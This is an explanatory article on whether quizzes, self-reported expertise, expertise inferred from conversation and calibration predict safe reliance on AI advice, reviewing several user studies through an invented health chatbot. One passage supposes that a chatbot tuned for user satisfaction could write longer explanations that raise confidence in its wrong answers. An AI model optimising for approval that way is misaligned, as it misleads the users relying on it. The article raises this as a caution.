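# Competence scores as predictors of safe use of AI advice

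## What is a user-profiling scheme, and what counts as safe use of AI advice?

A user-profiling scheme is a system that estimates how competent a person is and changes the AI advice, its safeguards or the person's access accordingly. People who put medical, legal and financial questions to AI chatbots differ widely in what they already know. Warnings that protect a novice get in a nurse's way, and an answer written for a nurse may lead a novice to make a mistake. A scheme that could tell the two apart would serve both better. To do so, it needs a measurement, usually a quick and inexpensive one, that predicts whether a person will take good advice and reject bad advice later, where the scheme can't observe it.

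An invented health chatbot will serve as a running example. New users take a 20-question quiz. Anyone who gets 15 or more right receives fuller answers from then on, with dose ranges, rarer side effects and few reminders to see a doctor. Everyone else receives shorter answers and more warnings. The operator reasons that high scorers will notice the chatbot's mistakes.

The operator could have built the profile in other ways. The simplest is self-report, where the chatbot asks users whether they are health professionals and the operator accepts the answer without checking it. Another is inference from behaviour, where software looks for signs of competence in the conversation, such as technical vocabulary, precise follow-up questions or a habit of pushing back. The quiz is an example of a third source, testing, and quizzes can measure different things. A quiz might test knowledge of medical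 facts. It might be a calibration exercise, in which people answer a few questions and state how likely each answer is to be right, and the operator scores these probabilities against the correct answers. Or it might contain seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong pieces of AI advice that show whether the user catches them.

### Who proposes what

One proposal, the "AI Driver's Licence", would require people to take a short course, part technical and part ethical, and pass an online test before using an advanced AI system. An international standards body would write the requirements, independent organisations would issue the licences, and companies would have to turn away anyone without one. The main aim is to reduce misuse. The licence determines only whether a person gets access, whereas the health chatbot adjusts what it tells each person.

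*What if you fail your annual AI medical license driving test?*, a commentary in the trade publication The Medical Republic, reports that a narrower licence, for doctors, is under discussion in Australia. Its government sources are anonymous and the writer guessed much of the design, so it is evidence of little more than that people are discussing the idea. Under the scheme it describes, doctors would attend a couple of webinars or lectures, then take an online test, probably every year at first because the technology changes so fast. A doctor who failed could not formally use AI in consultations until passing, but could retake the test as often as necessary. Executives at two companies that train doctors backed the idea in principle. One of them, Ramesh Manocha of HealthEd, wanted to know whether the government would be testing skill, risk or both.

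The commentary suggests, as the central lesson, that doctors must personally review whatever the AI produces and make the final decision themselves. A test can easily establish that a doctor knows this rule. But the commentary also describes a hypothetical registrar in the 16th hour of a hospital shift with far too many patients to see, who knows the rule as well as anybody but may not follow it.

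Researchers on adaptive assistance, AI support that changes with the user, tend to start from behaviour instead. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues analysed more than 15,000 diagnostic decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical settings, including reading MRI scans, ECGs and X-rays. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's effect on the quality of decisions varied considerably between settings. It was largest for X-rays, while MRI readers strongly tended to keep their first view. The researchers want designers to fit the system to the user's role, expertise, seniority and skill, or to how appropriately the user has relied on AI so far. Designers could do this before deployment, while the system runs, or from one version to the next.

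A profile of how someone has handled AI advice is much closer to what the health chatbot's operator wants to know than a score on medical facts. It is also harder to produce, because somebody has to know the right diagnosis in every case. These measurements describe how groups of clinicians behaved with the systems they had. Campagner and colleagues look to further studies in each setting to find out which system suits which clinician.

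### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act touches on the competence of people who use AI in two places, and it prescribes a test in neither.

The first is Article 4, on AI literacy. It originally required every organisation that provides or deploys AI to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among its staff. Lawmakers softened it in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Organisations must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, taking account of people's technical knowledge, experience and training, and of the context of use. They need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the recitals, lawmakers made the change because strict duties did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms most.

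According to *AI literacy*, guidance from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, organisations can comply with Article 4 without standardised training or a certificate. But the regulator warns that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of an organisation's duty of care, particularly if harm results, and it recommends keeping records. Article 4 would hardly apply to the health chatbot's users in any case, because it covers staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf, not members of the public asking about ibuprofen.

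The second place concerns the people who oversee high-risk AI systems, which carry the Act's heaviest duties short of a ban. Article 26(2) requires organisations that deploy such systems to assign competent people to oversight, according to a summary by the compliance site Agent Liability EU. Article 14, which covers the systems' design, requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the human tendency to over-rely on AI output. The 2026 amendments left the wording of both articles unchanged but moved the dates on which they take effect. Both will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law. The Act leaves the people who appoint overseers to work out how to recognise a competent one.

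### Competence, identity and intent

Some AI developers run trusted-access programmes, which open riskier capabilities to customers after checking who they are, whom they work for and what they intend to do. These checks don't measure competence. A verified toxicologist with good intentions can still accept a wrong dose from a chatbot, and someone planning a poisoning might score well on a competence quiz. Vetting protects other people from the user, whereas a competence profile protects the user, and anyone who depends on the user's decisions, from bad advice.

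The "AI Driver's Licence" combines the two jobs, using an identity document and ethics training for one and a knowledge test for the other. Combining them may be reasonable, since a nurse's registration number is some evidence that its holder once passed nursing exams. But success at one job is no evidence of success at the other. A programme that keeps out malicious users may have no effect on how often the remaining users accept a wrong answer.

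### Measuring reliance

The criterion is the outcome that a score has to predict, which here is safe reliance in real use. Reliance is what people do with the advice, whereas trust is an attitude that researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and warn against inferring one from the other, since people can report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

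Over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. The simplest measures are the share of incorrect advice that a user accepts and the share of correct advice that the user rejects.

Suppose the health chatbot answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 right. User A accepts every answer and so makes 80 correct decisions. User B accepts 68 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. B gives the correct answer to the 12 questions where B rejects wrong advice, and so also makes 80 correct decisions. Their accuracy is the same, but A has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of zero, while B's rates are 40% and 15%.

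Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out why accuracy hides this. Final accuracy is the share of cases where the person accepts right advice plus the share where the person overrides wrong advice. The AI's own accuracy is the share where the person accepts right advice plus the share where the person overrides right advice. Subtract one from the other, and what the human adds is

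final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides.

For user B that is 12 − 12 = 0, so B's effort produces no net gain in accuracy. The amount of reliance is also a poor guide. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an AI that is right 7 times in 10 and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. The person's accuracy is 100% if those are the 7 right ones, but 40% if they include all 3 wrong ones.

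Which of the two users is safer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If accepting a wrong answer does harm *h* and rejecting a right one does harm *k*, User A's errors do 20*h* of harm in total and User B's do 8*h* + 12*k*. The difference is 12(*h* − *k*), so User B is safer if over-reliance does more harm than under-reliance, and User A is safer if it does less.

Suppose a chatbot's wrong answers tell people with a serious symptom to stay at home, and its right answers tell people with a harmless symptom the same thing. User A stays at home with the serious symptom all 20 times. User B does so only 8 times, but also makes 12 needless appointments for the harmless one. Most people would rather be B. Now suppose the right answers tell people to keep taking a medicine they need, and the wrong ones recommend a useless but harmless supplement. User B stops taking the necessary medicine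 12 times, and A never does. A scheme that penalizes only over-reliance would rank B above A in both situations, which would be the wrong order in the second.

The tie at 80% also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If both users keep the same habits and the chatbot is right 95 times in 100, A makes 95 correct decisions and B just under 84. If it is right only 60 times, A drops to 60 and B to 75. Real users' habits would probably change, though. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments by Dunning and others in which people over-relied on a highly capable AI and under-relied on a weaker one. Either way, how safely someone uses AI advice depends on the system giving it, so a score collected with one model may no longer apply when the operator switches to another.

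### What the first answer adds

So far the example has used only the advice and the final decision. Many experiments also ask people for their own answer before showing them the advice, which gives eight possible patterns for each question. Researchers classify these patterns in more than one way. The "traditional" view in the table depends only on whether the final decision followed the advice and whether the advice was right. The "appropriateness" view, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because a person who already agreed with the AI has given no sign of relying on it. The last two columns use invented first answers, identical for users A and B, with 74 of the 100 correct.

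| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | not counted | 6 | 6 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | 0 | 0 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | 0 | 12 |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | 20 | 8 |
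| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | 14 | 2 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | 0 | 12 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | not counted | 0 | 0 |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | 60 | 60 |

The appropriateness view uses two measures. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, among those where the person started wrong and the AI was right. User A switched in 20 out of 20 such cases, and user B in 8 out of 20, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, among those where the person started right and the AI was wrong. User A did so in 0 out of 14 cases, and user B in 12 out of 14, about 86%. A user with perfect judgement would score 100% on both measures.

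By the traditional count, B over-relied 8 times. But in 6 of those cases, B's first answer, given before the chatbot offered any advice, already contained the same mistake. The advice led B to abandon a right answer only twice, and B's main weakness is stubbornness rather than over-reliance.

Other common measures do less well on this pair. Agreement, the share of final decisions that match the AI, is 100% for A and 76% for B. The switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, is 100% for A and 29% for B. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right. Accuracy after initial disagreement is 20 out of 34 for both users, so it cannot distinguish them.

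The terms can also be misleading. In another classification, the "dominance" view, Cabitza and colleagues use "beneficial over-reliance" to describe a person who starts with a wrong answer and switches to correct advice, which most people would call taking good advice.

These measures work in an experiment, where the researcher knows the right answer and can make people commit to their own answer first. Someone typing a question into a health chatbot has usually not written down a first answer, and the operator often does not know the right one. The advice may also be a page of text that is right in most places and wrong in one. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used lay people or crowd workers, 7 used a simulated AI, and few followed how reliance develops over time. So researchers have decent measures of reliance, but they have mostly applied them to short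 tasks that participants had little reason to care about.

### Judging a score

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Someone who says "80% sure" on fifty questions and gets forty of them right is well calibrated at that level. Discrimination is being surer when right than when wrong, whatever the average level of confidence. A person can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, suppose two people each get 60% of a quiz right. The first says "60% sure" every time, which is perfectly calibrated but shows no discrimination, because the stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. The second says "90%" on every right answer and "70%" on every wrong one. This person is overconfident, with an average of 82%, but anyone could use the stated confidence to separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

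The second person's skill seems more useful for deciding when to defer to a chatbot, but many scoring rules for calibration exercises combine the two skills. Both involve judging one's own answers. Judging the AI's answers is a separate skill, although researchers who study reliance also use the word "discriminate" for it.

Reliability is how consistent a person's score would be if they took the test again. A 20-question quiz is not very reliable for people near the pass mark. A user who would get 70% of such questions right in the long run has about a 42% chance of passing any one quiz by scoring 15 or better. If this user took two equally hard quizzes with fresh questions, the results would differ almost half the time, and the chatbot would treat the same person as an expert after one quiz and a novice after the other. If resits are free, the same user has about an 80% chance of passing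 at least once in three attempts, even without learning anything in between. People far above or below the pass mark would get more consistent results, so how much this matters depends on how many users are close to it.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts the criterion measured later and separately. If researchers take the quiz score and the reliance measure from the same ten-minute session, a participant who is bored or good at online tests will look consistent across the two for reasons unrelated to health advice. The health chatbot's operator needs to know whether March's quiz score forecasts what users do with wrong advice in June. A weak forecast produces both false passes, where the test clears unsafe users, and false flags, where it marks safe users as unsafe.

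### From a quiz score to safe use

To conclude that a user who scored 16 out of 20 can safely have fuller answers and fewer warnings, the operator has to assume all of the following.

1. The score reflects the person, and would come out about the same on another day without a search engine in the next tab.
2. Whatever the quiz measures, be it medical knowledge or calibration or a sharp eye for seeded errors, goes together with telling right AI advice from wrong.
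3. The skill carries over from the quiz's questions to the ones that matter, for instance from general knowledge to drug interactions.
4. People who can spot wrong advice in a quiz also act on it in real use, when they are tired, worried or in a hurry.
5. All this stays true once users know that a high score buys them something. Goodhart's law is the name for the worry here: a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people are rewarded for scoring well on it.
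6. Treating high and low scorers differently leaves people better off than giving everyone the same chatbot.

The first five are about prediction, and the sixth is about what the operator does with the prediction. The sixth can fail even if the others hold, for example if the shorter answers leave low scorers worse informed than before.

Each imperfect link in the chain weakens the relationship between quiz score and safe use. A correlation of 0.7 would be a strong result in most psychological research. If each of the first four links were that strong, and each stage affected the next only through that link, the correlation between quiz score and safe use would be 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. The score would then account for roughly 6% of the variation between users in how safely they rely on the chatbot.

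## Do claims of expertise, or signs of it in conversation, predict safe use?

The health chatbot's operator could replace a quiz with a menu offering "health professional" and "member of the public", which costs almost nothing, or with software that guesses expertise from what people type. Both methods still depend on the second assumption in the operator's chain, that people who claim expertise or sound expert are better at telling right AI advice from wrong. Researchers have tested this directly for claimed expertise, on a small scale and with old models, but the studies of inferred expertise described below tested something easier.

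### How well people judge what they know

Self-ratings give some indication of knowledge. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 university students used a chatbot to research three topics, one each from chemistry, computer science and business, spending 25 minutes on each. The students rated their expertise in each topic and took a quiz marked out of nine. Self-declared novices averaged between 5.1 and 5.8, depending on the topic, while students who called themselves proficient or expert averaged above 7.

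The study's conditions favoured self-report. Park and colleagues recruited about a third of the students from each field, so a chemistry student rated herself on both molecular symmetry and consolidated financial statements, and needed little self-knowledge to rate the first higher. Few students placed themselves at the top of the scale, so the averages for that group are unreliable. The ratings also changed within a session, rising as students got used to a topic and falling when they met a concept they didn't know. A single rating at sign-up would miss these changes.

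People find it harder to predict how many questions they will get right than to say whether they know more than a beginner, and they err in both directions. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 problems from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. They scored about 3 points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

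The 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) underestimated their scores on a six-question test. On average, they predicted between 0.5 and 0.9 fewer right answers than they got. This happened in all five conditions, which ranged from no AI to an AI assistant combined with feedback and rewards for effort.

So self-ratings may rank people in roughly the right order and still be a poor guide to whether any of them meets a given standard. The health chatbot's operator needs to know whether a user meets the standard, because someone who knows more medicine than most people may still not know enough to notice a wrong dose.

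### Claimed expertise and spotting wrong answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recruited participants online in the United States and showed them multiple-choice questions with a language model's answer and explanation. Participants first stated how likely the model's answer was to be right, then chose an answer themselves. Each person saw 40 questions from ten subjects, such as high-school physics and world history. At the end, participants estimated how well they would do on similar questions in each subject, and the researchers used these estimates to measure claimed expertise.

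The researchers measured discrimination with the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a participant had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer from the model than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Blind guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

In the GPT-3.5 experiments, participants' confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better in topics where they expected to score above 50% (AUC 0.600) than in topics where they expected to score below that (AUC 0.579). With the higher AUC, about two more pairs in a hundred, each with one right and one wrong answer, were ranked correctly. Calibration was equally poor in both sets of topics, with stated confidence missing the model's actual success rate by about 29 percentage points on average. Claimed expertise made no difference with Google's PaLM 2 either.

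The researchers found no effect of claimed expertise, but this is only weak evidence that there is none, partly because of the Bayes factor they report. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a real difference with how well they fit no difference. Theirs was below 1, which favors no difference, but on the scale they use, a value has to fall below one third to count as even moderate evidence.

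Hardly any real experts took part in the experiment. The typical participant expected to get between 30% and 45% of the questions right, depending on the subject, and blind guessing among four options would get 25%. The "more expert" group consisted of lay people who thought they would get more than half right. From this, the operator can conclude that a member of the public who feels well informed about health may be no better than others at spotting the chatbot's mistakes. The experiment provides very little evidence about whether a pharmacist would be better at it, though most people would expect so.

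The models, GPT-3.5 from 2022 and PaLM 2 from 2023, are also old. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the full question set right. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. Subject knowledge could then matter more, because the errors anyone can see have disappeared, or less, if the remaining errors fool everybody.

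The participants' choices suggest why feeling knowledgeable helped so little. They went along with the model in 82% of cases. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. Losing about six right answers per hundred overrides, in the 18% of cases where people overrode the model, should lower accuracy by about one percentage point. The actual gaps were close to that, with participants averaging 51% against GPT-3.5's 52%, and 45% against PaLM 2's 47%.

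Judging an AI's answers also looks harder than judging one's own, although the two measurements come from different tasks. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people's confidence in their own test answers had an average AUC of 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with an AI assistant. These averages exclude nearly half of the people in those two conditions, because AUC can't be calculated for someone who got everything right or everything wrong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants judging a model's answers from its usual explanations had an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60.

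GPT-3.5's internal probabilities, which participants never saw, were a much better clue to which of its answers were right, with an AUC of 0.751. Steyvers and colleagues used data from a second set of experiments to simulate an assistant that says "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low and "I am sure" when it is high. In the simulation, people were clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results suggest that an operator deciding where to put a warning would learn more from the model's confidence than from what users say about themselves.

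However, better discrimination did not lead to better answers. People now had a fair idea of when the model was wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. Users of a health chatbot are better off in this respect because they can ring a pharmacist if they doubt a dose, while participants in the experiment had to pick one of four options on the spot.

### Knowing about AI

The operator could ask people about AI instead of medicine. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, however, people who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately, even though understanding that chatbots invent things ought to make people more careful with them.

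One possible explanation is that familiarity with AI leads people to trust it too much. Someone who believes they scored 17 when they scored 13 has presumably missed some mistakes, either the AI's or their own. Another is that the questionnaire is also a self-rating, and some people may simply rate themselves generously on everything. In a group that overestimates its scores on average, these people will appear both the most AI-literate and the least accurate about their scores. In a group that underestimates its scores, like the one in *Designing Against Deskilling*, the same habit would make people who rate themselves as AI experts appear more accurate than everyone else.

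A test of AI literacy with right and wrong answers would remove this problem, since it scores what people know rather than how they rate themselves. But someone who knows a lot about AI may still not notice that a particular answer about ibuprofen is wrong. Other questionnaires ask about disposition. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to test whether answers about personality and cultural norms predict reliance.

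A user ticking a box marked "I know how AI works" is no reason for the health chatbot to drop its warnings, and if the first reading is right, it may be a reason to keep them.

### Guessing expertise from the conversation

Inferring people's expertise from their conversations avoids the risk that they will overrate themselves when asked. The largest study to do this, *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025), covers 25,033 conversations that people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot in June 2024. The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo the user's side of each conversation and descriptions of five levels of expertise, and had it choose one level. In these descriptions, a novice may ask vague questions or start from false assumptions, while an expert can use specialised terms and cite authoritative sources. GPT-4-Turbo labelled 63.9% of users as novices and 1.6% as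 experts.

These labels depend heavily on how a person writes. A nurse who types "max ibuprofen adult?" between patients gives the model almost no evidence of her expertise, while a parent who has spent the evening on medical forums may use textbook terminology.

To check the labels, three of the researchers each read 50 conversations and assigned levels by hand, using three levels because they found five very hard to tell apart. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with them at least 70% of the time. That much agreement is easy to reach when most users fall into one group. If the three-level version merges novices with beginners, 76.5% of users in the whole collection are in the bottom level, and a program that labelled everybody a beginner would agree with GPT-4-Turbo about three times in four. The researchers also had only the transcripts, so their agreement with the model shows that both formed a similar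 impression of how the user sounded.

Park and colleagues, the researchers who quizzed the 40 students, had something better to compare with, because their students had rated their own expertise for every question they typed. When they ran the Copilot method on these students' questions, its labels missed the self-ratings by 1.3 levels on average, on a five-level scale. Three other existing methods missed by between 1.2 and 1.4. Yet 651 of the 1,270 questions came with a self-rating of "novice", so a program that answered "novice" every time would miss by only 0.95. (The comparison is rough for the Copilot method, which Park and colleagues scored by session instead of by question.)

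Their own system, also called ExPerT, missed by only 0.4. It works in the following way.

1. While the user types, the software records how long each key stays down, the gaps between keystrokes, the typing speed and the number of backspaces, and it summarises these for each word.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, receives this summary and the text of the question. It also receives ten other questions from the same user, each with the level that the user claimed for it.
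3. The model estimates the user's usual level from those ten examples.
4. It then adjusts that level for the current question, normally by one step at most. A request for a definition counts downwards, and a question about constraints or unusual cases can count upwards. Hesitation while typing a technical term also counts downwards.

How a person types can help a model judge their expertise. In one example, a student asked the chatbot to explain everything it knew about two methods that computers use to schedule tasks. From the text alone, GPT-4.1 classified the student as a novice who wanted an overview. With the added information that the student had typed the technical terms quickly and without corrections, it chose "expert", which matched the student's self-rating.

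On average, though, keystroke data added fairly little. The error was 0.49 with the text and ten earlier examples, and 0.40 for the full system, which also used keystrokes. Most of the gain over older methods probably comes from the user's ten earlier self-ratings, since the system did worse when its examples came from other people. ExPerT may largely be reproducing those self-ratings, but the main comparison doesn't include a rule that simply repeats the level each user usually claims.

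The system was also least accurate for experts, the group that matters most to an operator who wants to relax safeguards. The F1 score for each level combines the share of the system's labels that matched people's self-ratings with the share of questions with that self-rating that the system found. It was 0.86 for novices and 0.43 for experts. If the two shares were equal for experts, more than half of the questions labelled "expert" would have come from people who didn't claim to be experts on that question. Some of those people would have rated themselves one level below, an error that isn't serious when the level only affects style. The expert score is uncertain, with a range of about 0.27 to 0.57, because there were only 45 "expert" questions.

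The laboratory setting also helped, because the students used computers that Park and colleagues provided, with copying and pasting disabled. Outside the laboratory, people paste, dictate, and type one-handed on their phones while travelling. Park and colleagues warn that fatigue, an unfamiliar device or a motor impairment can change someone's typing for reasons unrelated to expertise. Many users of a health chatbot are tired, ill or disabled, so judging expertise from typing could wrongly classify a doctor with a tremor as a novice.

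### Guessing from a single question

A new user has no history, so the operator may have only one question from which to judge their expertise. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, tested how consistently GPT-4o makes that judgment. They gave it exam questions as though users had typed them, and asked it to pick one of five levels of expertise or "unknown". They ran each question five times and measured the agreement between runs with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

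With a simple prompt, kappa was 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another. The model chose "unknown" 28% of the time on the first set and 83% on the second. It could therefore label the same user a novice in one run and proficient in another.

Exam questions are an odd substitute for real messages because they contain no information about the person asking. "Unknown" is arguably the right answer to all of them, so the experiment mainly measures how often a model guesses. On the first set, GPT-4o named a level 72% of the time with nothing to base it on. A model may well be more consistent on real messages, which contain more clues, but consistency is not enough. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised kappa to 0.85 on the first set without giving the model any more information about the user, so an operator who looked only at consistency would wrongly think the problem was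 solved.

Cao and Huang address this by having the chatbot ask the user a question or two before it answers. In their trials with human participants, a system built on GPT-4o identified the right level 69% of the time on one set and 77% on the other, compared with 20% for an earlier method that relied on conversation history. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were 67% and 56%.

Cao and Huang assigned each participant the "right" level to act out, along with a list of concepts that someone at that level would know. The results show that a chatbot can often recognise which level a person is acting out, and anyone who wanted to pass as an expert would be doing much the same as these participants. Still, asking questions adds information that the first message lacks and that no processing of that message could supply.

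### Why satisfaction and self-ratings are the wrong yardsticks

Someone building such a system needs a standard to score it against, and self-ratings are easy to collect, but they limit how well the system can predict safe use. If the inferred level adds no information about safe use beyond the claimed level, the correlations multiply, as they did along the chain from quiz score to safe use. With a correlation of 0.2 between claimed expertise and safe use, and 0.8 between the inferred and claimed levels, the inferred level correlates at only 0.16 with safe use. The operator would get a better predictor by asking users to choose their level from a menu. Even if the inferred level matched the self-rating perfectly, it would predict safe use only as well as the menu does.

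Inferring a user's expertise from conversation can improve on asking about it only when the inference differs from the self-rating for good reason. For example, a user might claim to be an expert and then ask which antibiotic works best against flu. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so a system meant for safety should treat this user as a novice on the subject. If the system were scored against self-ratings, that label would count as an error of four levels, the largest possible. A developer who tunes a system to agree with self-ratings will therefore train out the judgements that would make it more useful than asking. Park and colleagues caution that self-reported expertise may not match objective proficiency.

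The other common measure is user satisfaction, which is different from safe use. In the Copilot study, GPT-4 estimated the user's satisfaction from each conversation on a scale from −100 to 100. Estimated satisfaction was lower when the user seemed more expert than the chatbot, and the difference was larger for complex tasks. Because GPT-4 produced both the expertise labels and the satisfaction scores from the same transcripts, some of the link may come from how it rates conversations. Palta and colleagues stress that their results are correlational and rest on predicted labels.

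They also found that users at every level tended to be more satisfied when the chatbot answered like an expert. That seems to be a reason against giving novices simpler answers, and so against much of what a user-profiling scheme would do. But the researchers didn't measure whether the answers were right or what people did with them. User A in the running example, who accepts every answer the chatbot gives, may well be the most satisfied user, and a fluent, technical answer could count as a success even if it was wrong.

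Steyvers and colleagues have direct evidence that the answers people prefer can fail to protect them from errors. They cite research showing that people prefer longer explanations. In their own experiments, longer explanations made participants more confident in the model's answers, but no better at telling right ones from wrong. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase stating its confidence, a difference too small to support any conclusion. A chatbot that learned to please its users could therefore write longer explanations and make users more confident in its wrong answers.

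To test whether inferred expertise predicts safe use, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong and record who accepted them, which is harder than collecting star ratings. The Copilot study and the work on ExPerT didn't do this. Cao and Huang rated the accuracy of the chatbot's answers but didn't track whether users believed the wrong ones.

### What self-report is good for

For adjusting the style of an answer, asking users their level of expertise works about as well as inferring it. Park and colleagues invited 16 of their students back to rate three versions of the answer to each of their earlier questions, without knowing which was which. The version that ignored expertise averaged 3.59 out of five, the one that used the level the student had claimed averaged 4.01, and the one that used the level ExPerT had inferred averaged 3.98. Knowing the level clearly helped, but recording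 keystrokes to infer it had no advantage over asking the student.

When students asked questions as novices, answers written for that level raised the average rating from 3.60 to 4.08. When they asked as experts, answers written for experts raised it from 3.52 to 4.28, although there were only 25 of these questions. Students who placed themselves in the middle were as happy with the ordinary answer as with one written for their level.

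Satisfaction is a reasonable measure for this job because people can tell whether they understood an answer and whether its wording suited them. A nurse who reads "high blood pressure" instead of "hypertension" loses half a second, and a lay person who gets a page of jargon can ask for plain English. But a person who needed a warning has no way of noticing that it is missing.

Users can also supply context that no competence test would reveal. For example, the safe answer to a question about ibuprofen changes if the user mentions having kidney disease or says the question is about a small child. The operator can act on such statements without checking them, because a false one usually leads to nothing worse than an unnecessary caution. Removing cautions because a user makes an unchecked claim to be a doctor is much riskier.

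Even so, it is hard to change only the style of an answer. The ExPerT prompt for novices specifies feedback that "emphasizes essential ideas while avoiding unnecessary complexity". That is good teaching when the topic is task scheduling, but in an answer about a medicine, a rare side effect may be the first detail cut, leaving the novice with a clearer answer that omits something they needed to know. An operator who uses self-reported expertise to choose vocabulary would have to make sure that the doses, side effects and warnings stay the same in every version.

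## Does calibration predict who uses AI advice well, and can a short exercise measure it?

Anyone deciding whether to accept an AI's answer has to compare the AI's chance of being right with their own. Someone who feels 90% sure but is right only 65% of the time will reject advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time, and will usually do worse as a result. This is a better reason to expect calibration to predict safe use than the health chatbot's operator had for trusting claims of expertise. A user also can't do well on a calibration exercise merely by feeling knowledgeable.

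Researchers have found a small link between calibration and good use of AI. The link is stronger for accepting correct advice than for catching wrong advice, which is the skill the operator is looking for.

### Guessing ages with an AI assistant

*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test. It recruited 732 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each participant looked at 160 photographs of faces and used a slider to state the probability that the person was over 21. Half of the people pictured were aged 16 to 19, and the other half were 23 to 26. Participants received no feedback on their answers. They earned $5 for taking part, plus a chance of another $5 that was greatest if they reported what they believed.

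The researchers randomly chose 493 participants to have an AI assistant for half of the pictures. The assistant displayed its estimated probability that the person in the picture was over 21. Participants knew that it was more accurate than the average person, less accurate than the best, and well calibrated. The other 239 participants never saw the assistant.

The researchers used the 80 pictures that everyone judged without AI to measure each person's ability and calibration. Call the stated probability *b*. Above 50% it counts as a choice of "over 21", and below 50% as a choice of "under 21". Let *r* be 1 if the choice is right, 0 if it is wrong, and 0.5 if *b* is exactly 50%. Confidence in the choice is *k*, the larger of *b* and 1 − *b*, so a person who answers "20%" is 80% confident that the face is under 21. Then

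ability = average of *r*

net confidence = average of *k* − average of *r*

calibration = −|net confidence|

The best possible calibration score is zero. Someone who is 76% confident on average and right 65% of the time has a net confidence of +11 points and a calibration score of −11. If their average confidence were 54% instead, their calibration score would still be −11.

The researchers then looked at accuracy on the other 80 pictures. Participants without the AI got 65.5% of them right, and the AI raised this by 6.9 points on average. The benefit varied between people roughly as follows, with ability and calibration measured in standard deviations above or below the average:

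gain from AI = 6.2 − 2.2 × ability + 1.4 × calibration

The 6.2 differs from the raw average of 6.9 because the equation adjusts for small differences between the groups. Less able people gained more. Among people of equal ability, an extra standard deviation of calibration went with about 1.4 more percentage points of accuracy, or roughly one more right answer in 80 pictures.

Two checks support the idea that calibration itself matters. Among participants who never saw the AI, calibration had almost no relationship with accuracy once the researchers took ability into account. If calibration were just a second measure of ability, it should have predicted their accuracy too. Adding participants' scores on a 14-question reasoning test to the analysis also hardly changed the result for calibration.

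The published coefficients also give the expected accuracy of four kinds of participant, each one standard deviation above or below average on both measures.

| Participant | Accuracy alone | Gain from AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability, well calibrated | 62% | 9.7 points | 72% |
| Low ability, badly calibrated | 62% | 7.0 points | 69% |
| High ability, well calibrated | 70% | 5.4 points | 75% |
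| High ability, badly calibrated | 70% | 2.7 points | 72% |

The people who gained most from the AI ended up about as accurate as those who gained least. An operator would therefore rank the two groups far apart by how much they benefit from fuller answers, but close together by how few mistakes they make.

### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

The AI was right on about 76% of the pictures, slightly more often than the best group in the table. It scored higher than about 94% of the people who worked alone, and 68% of the participants it assisted would have done better by copying it every time. User A from the running example, who accepts every answer, would have done better than most people in this experiment.

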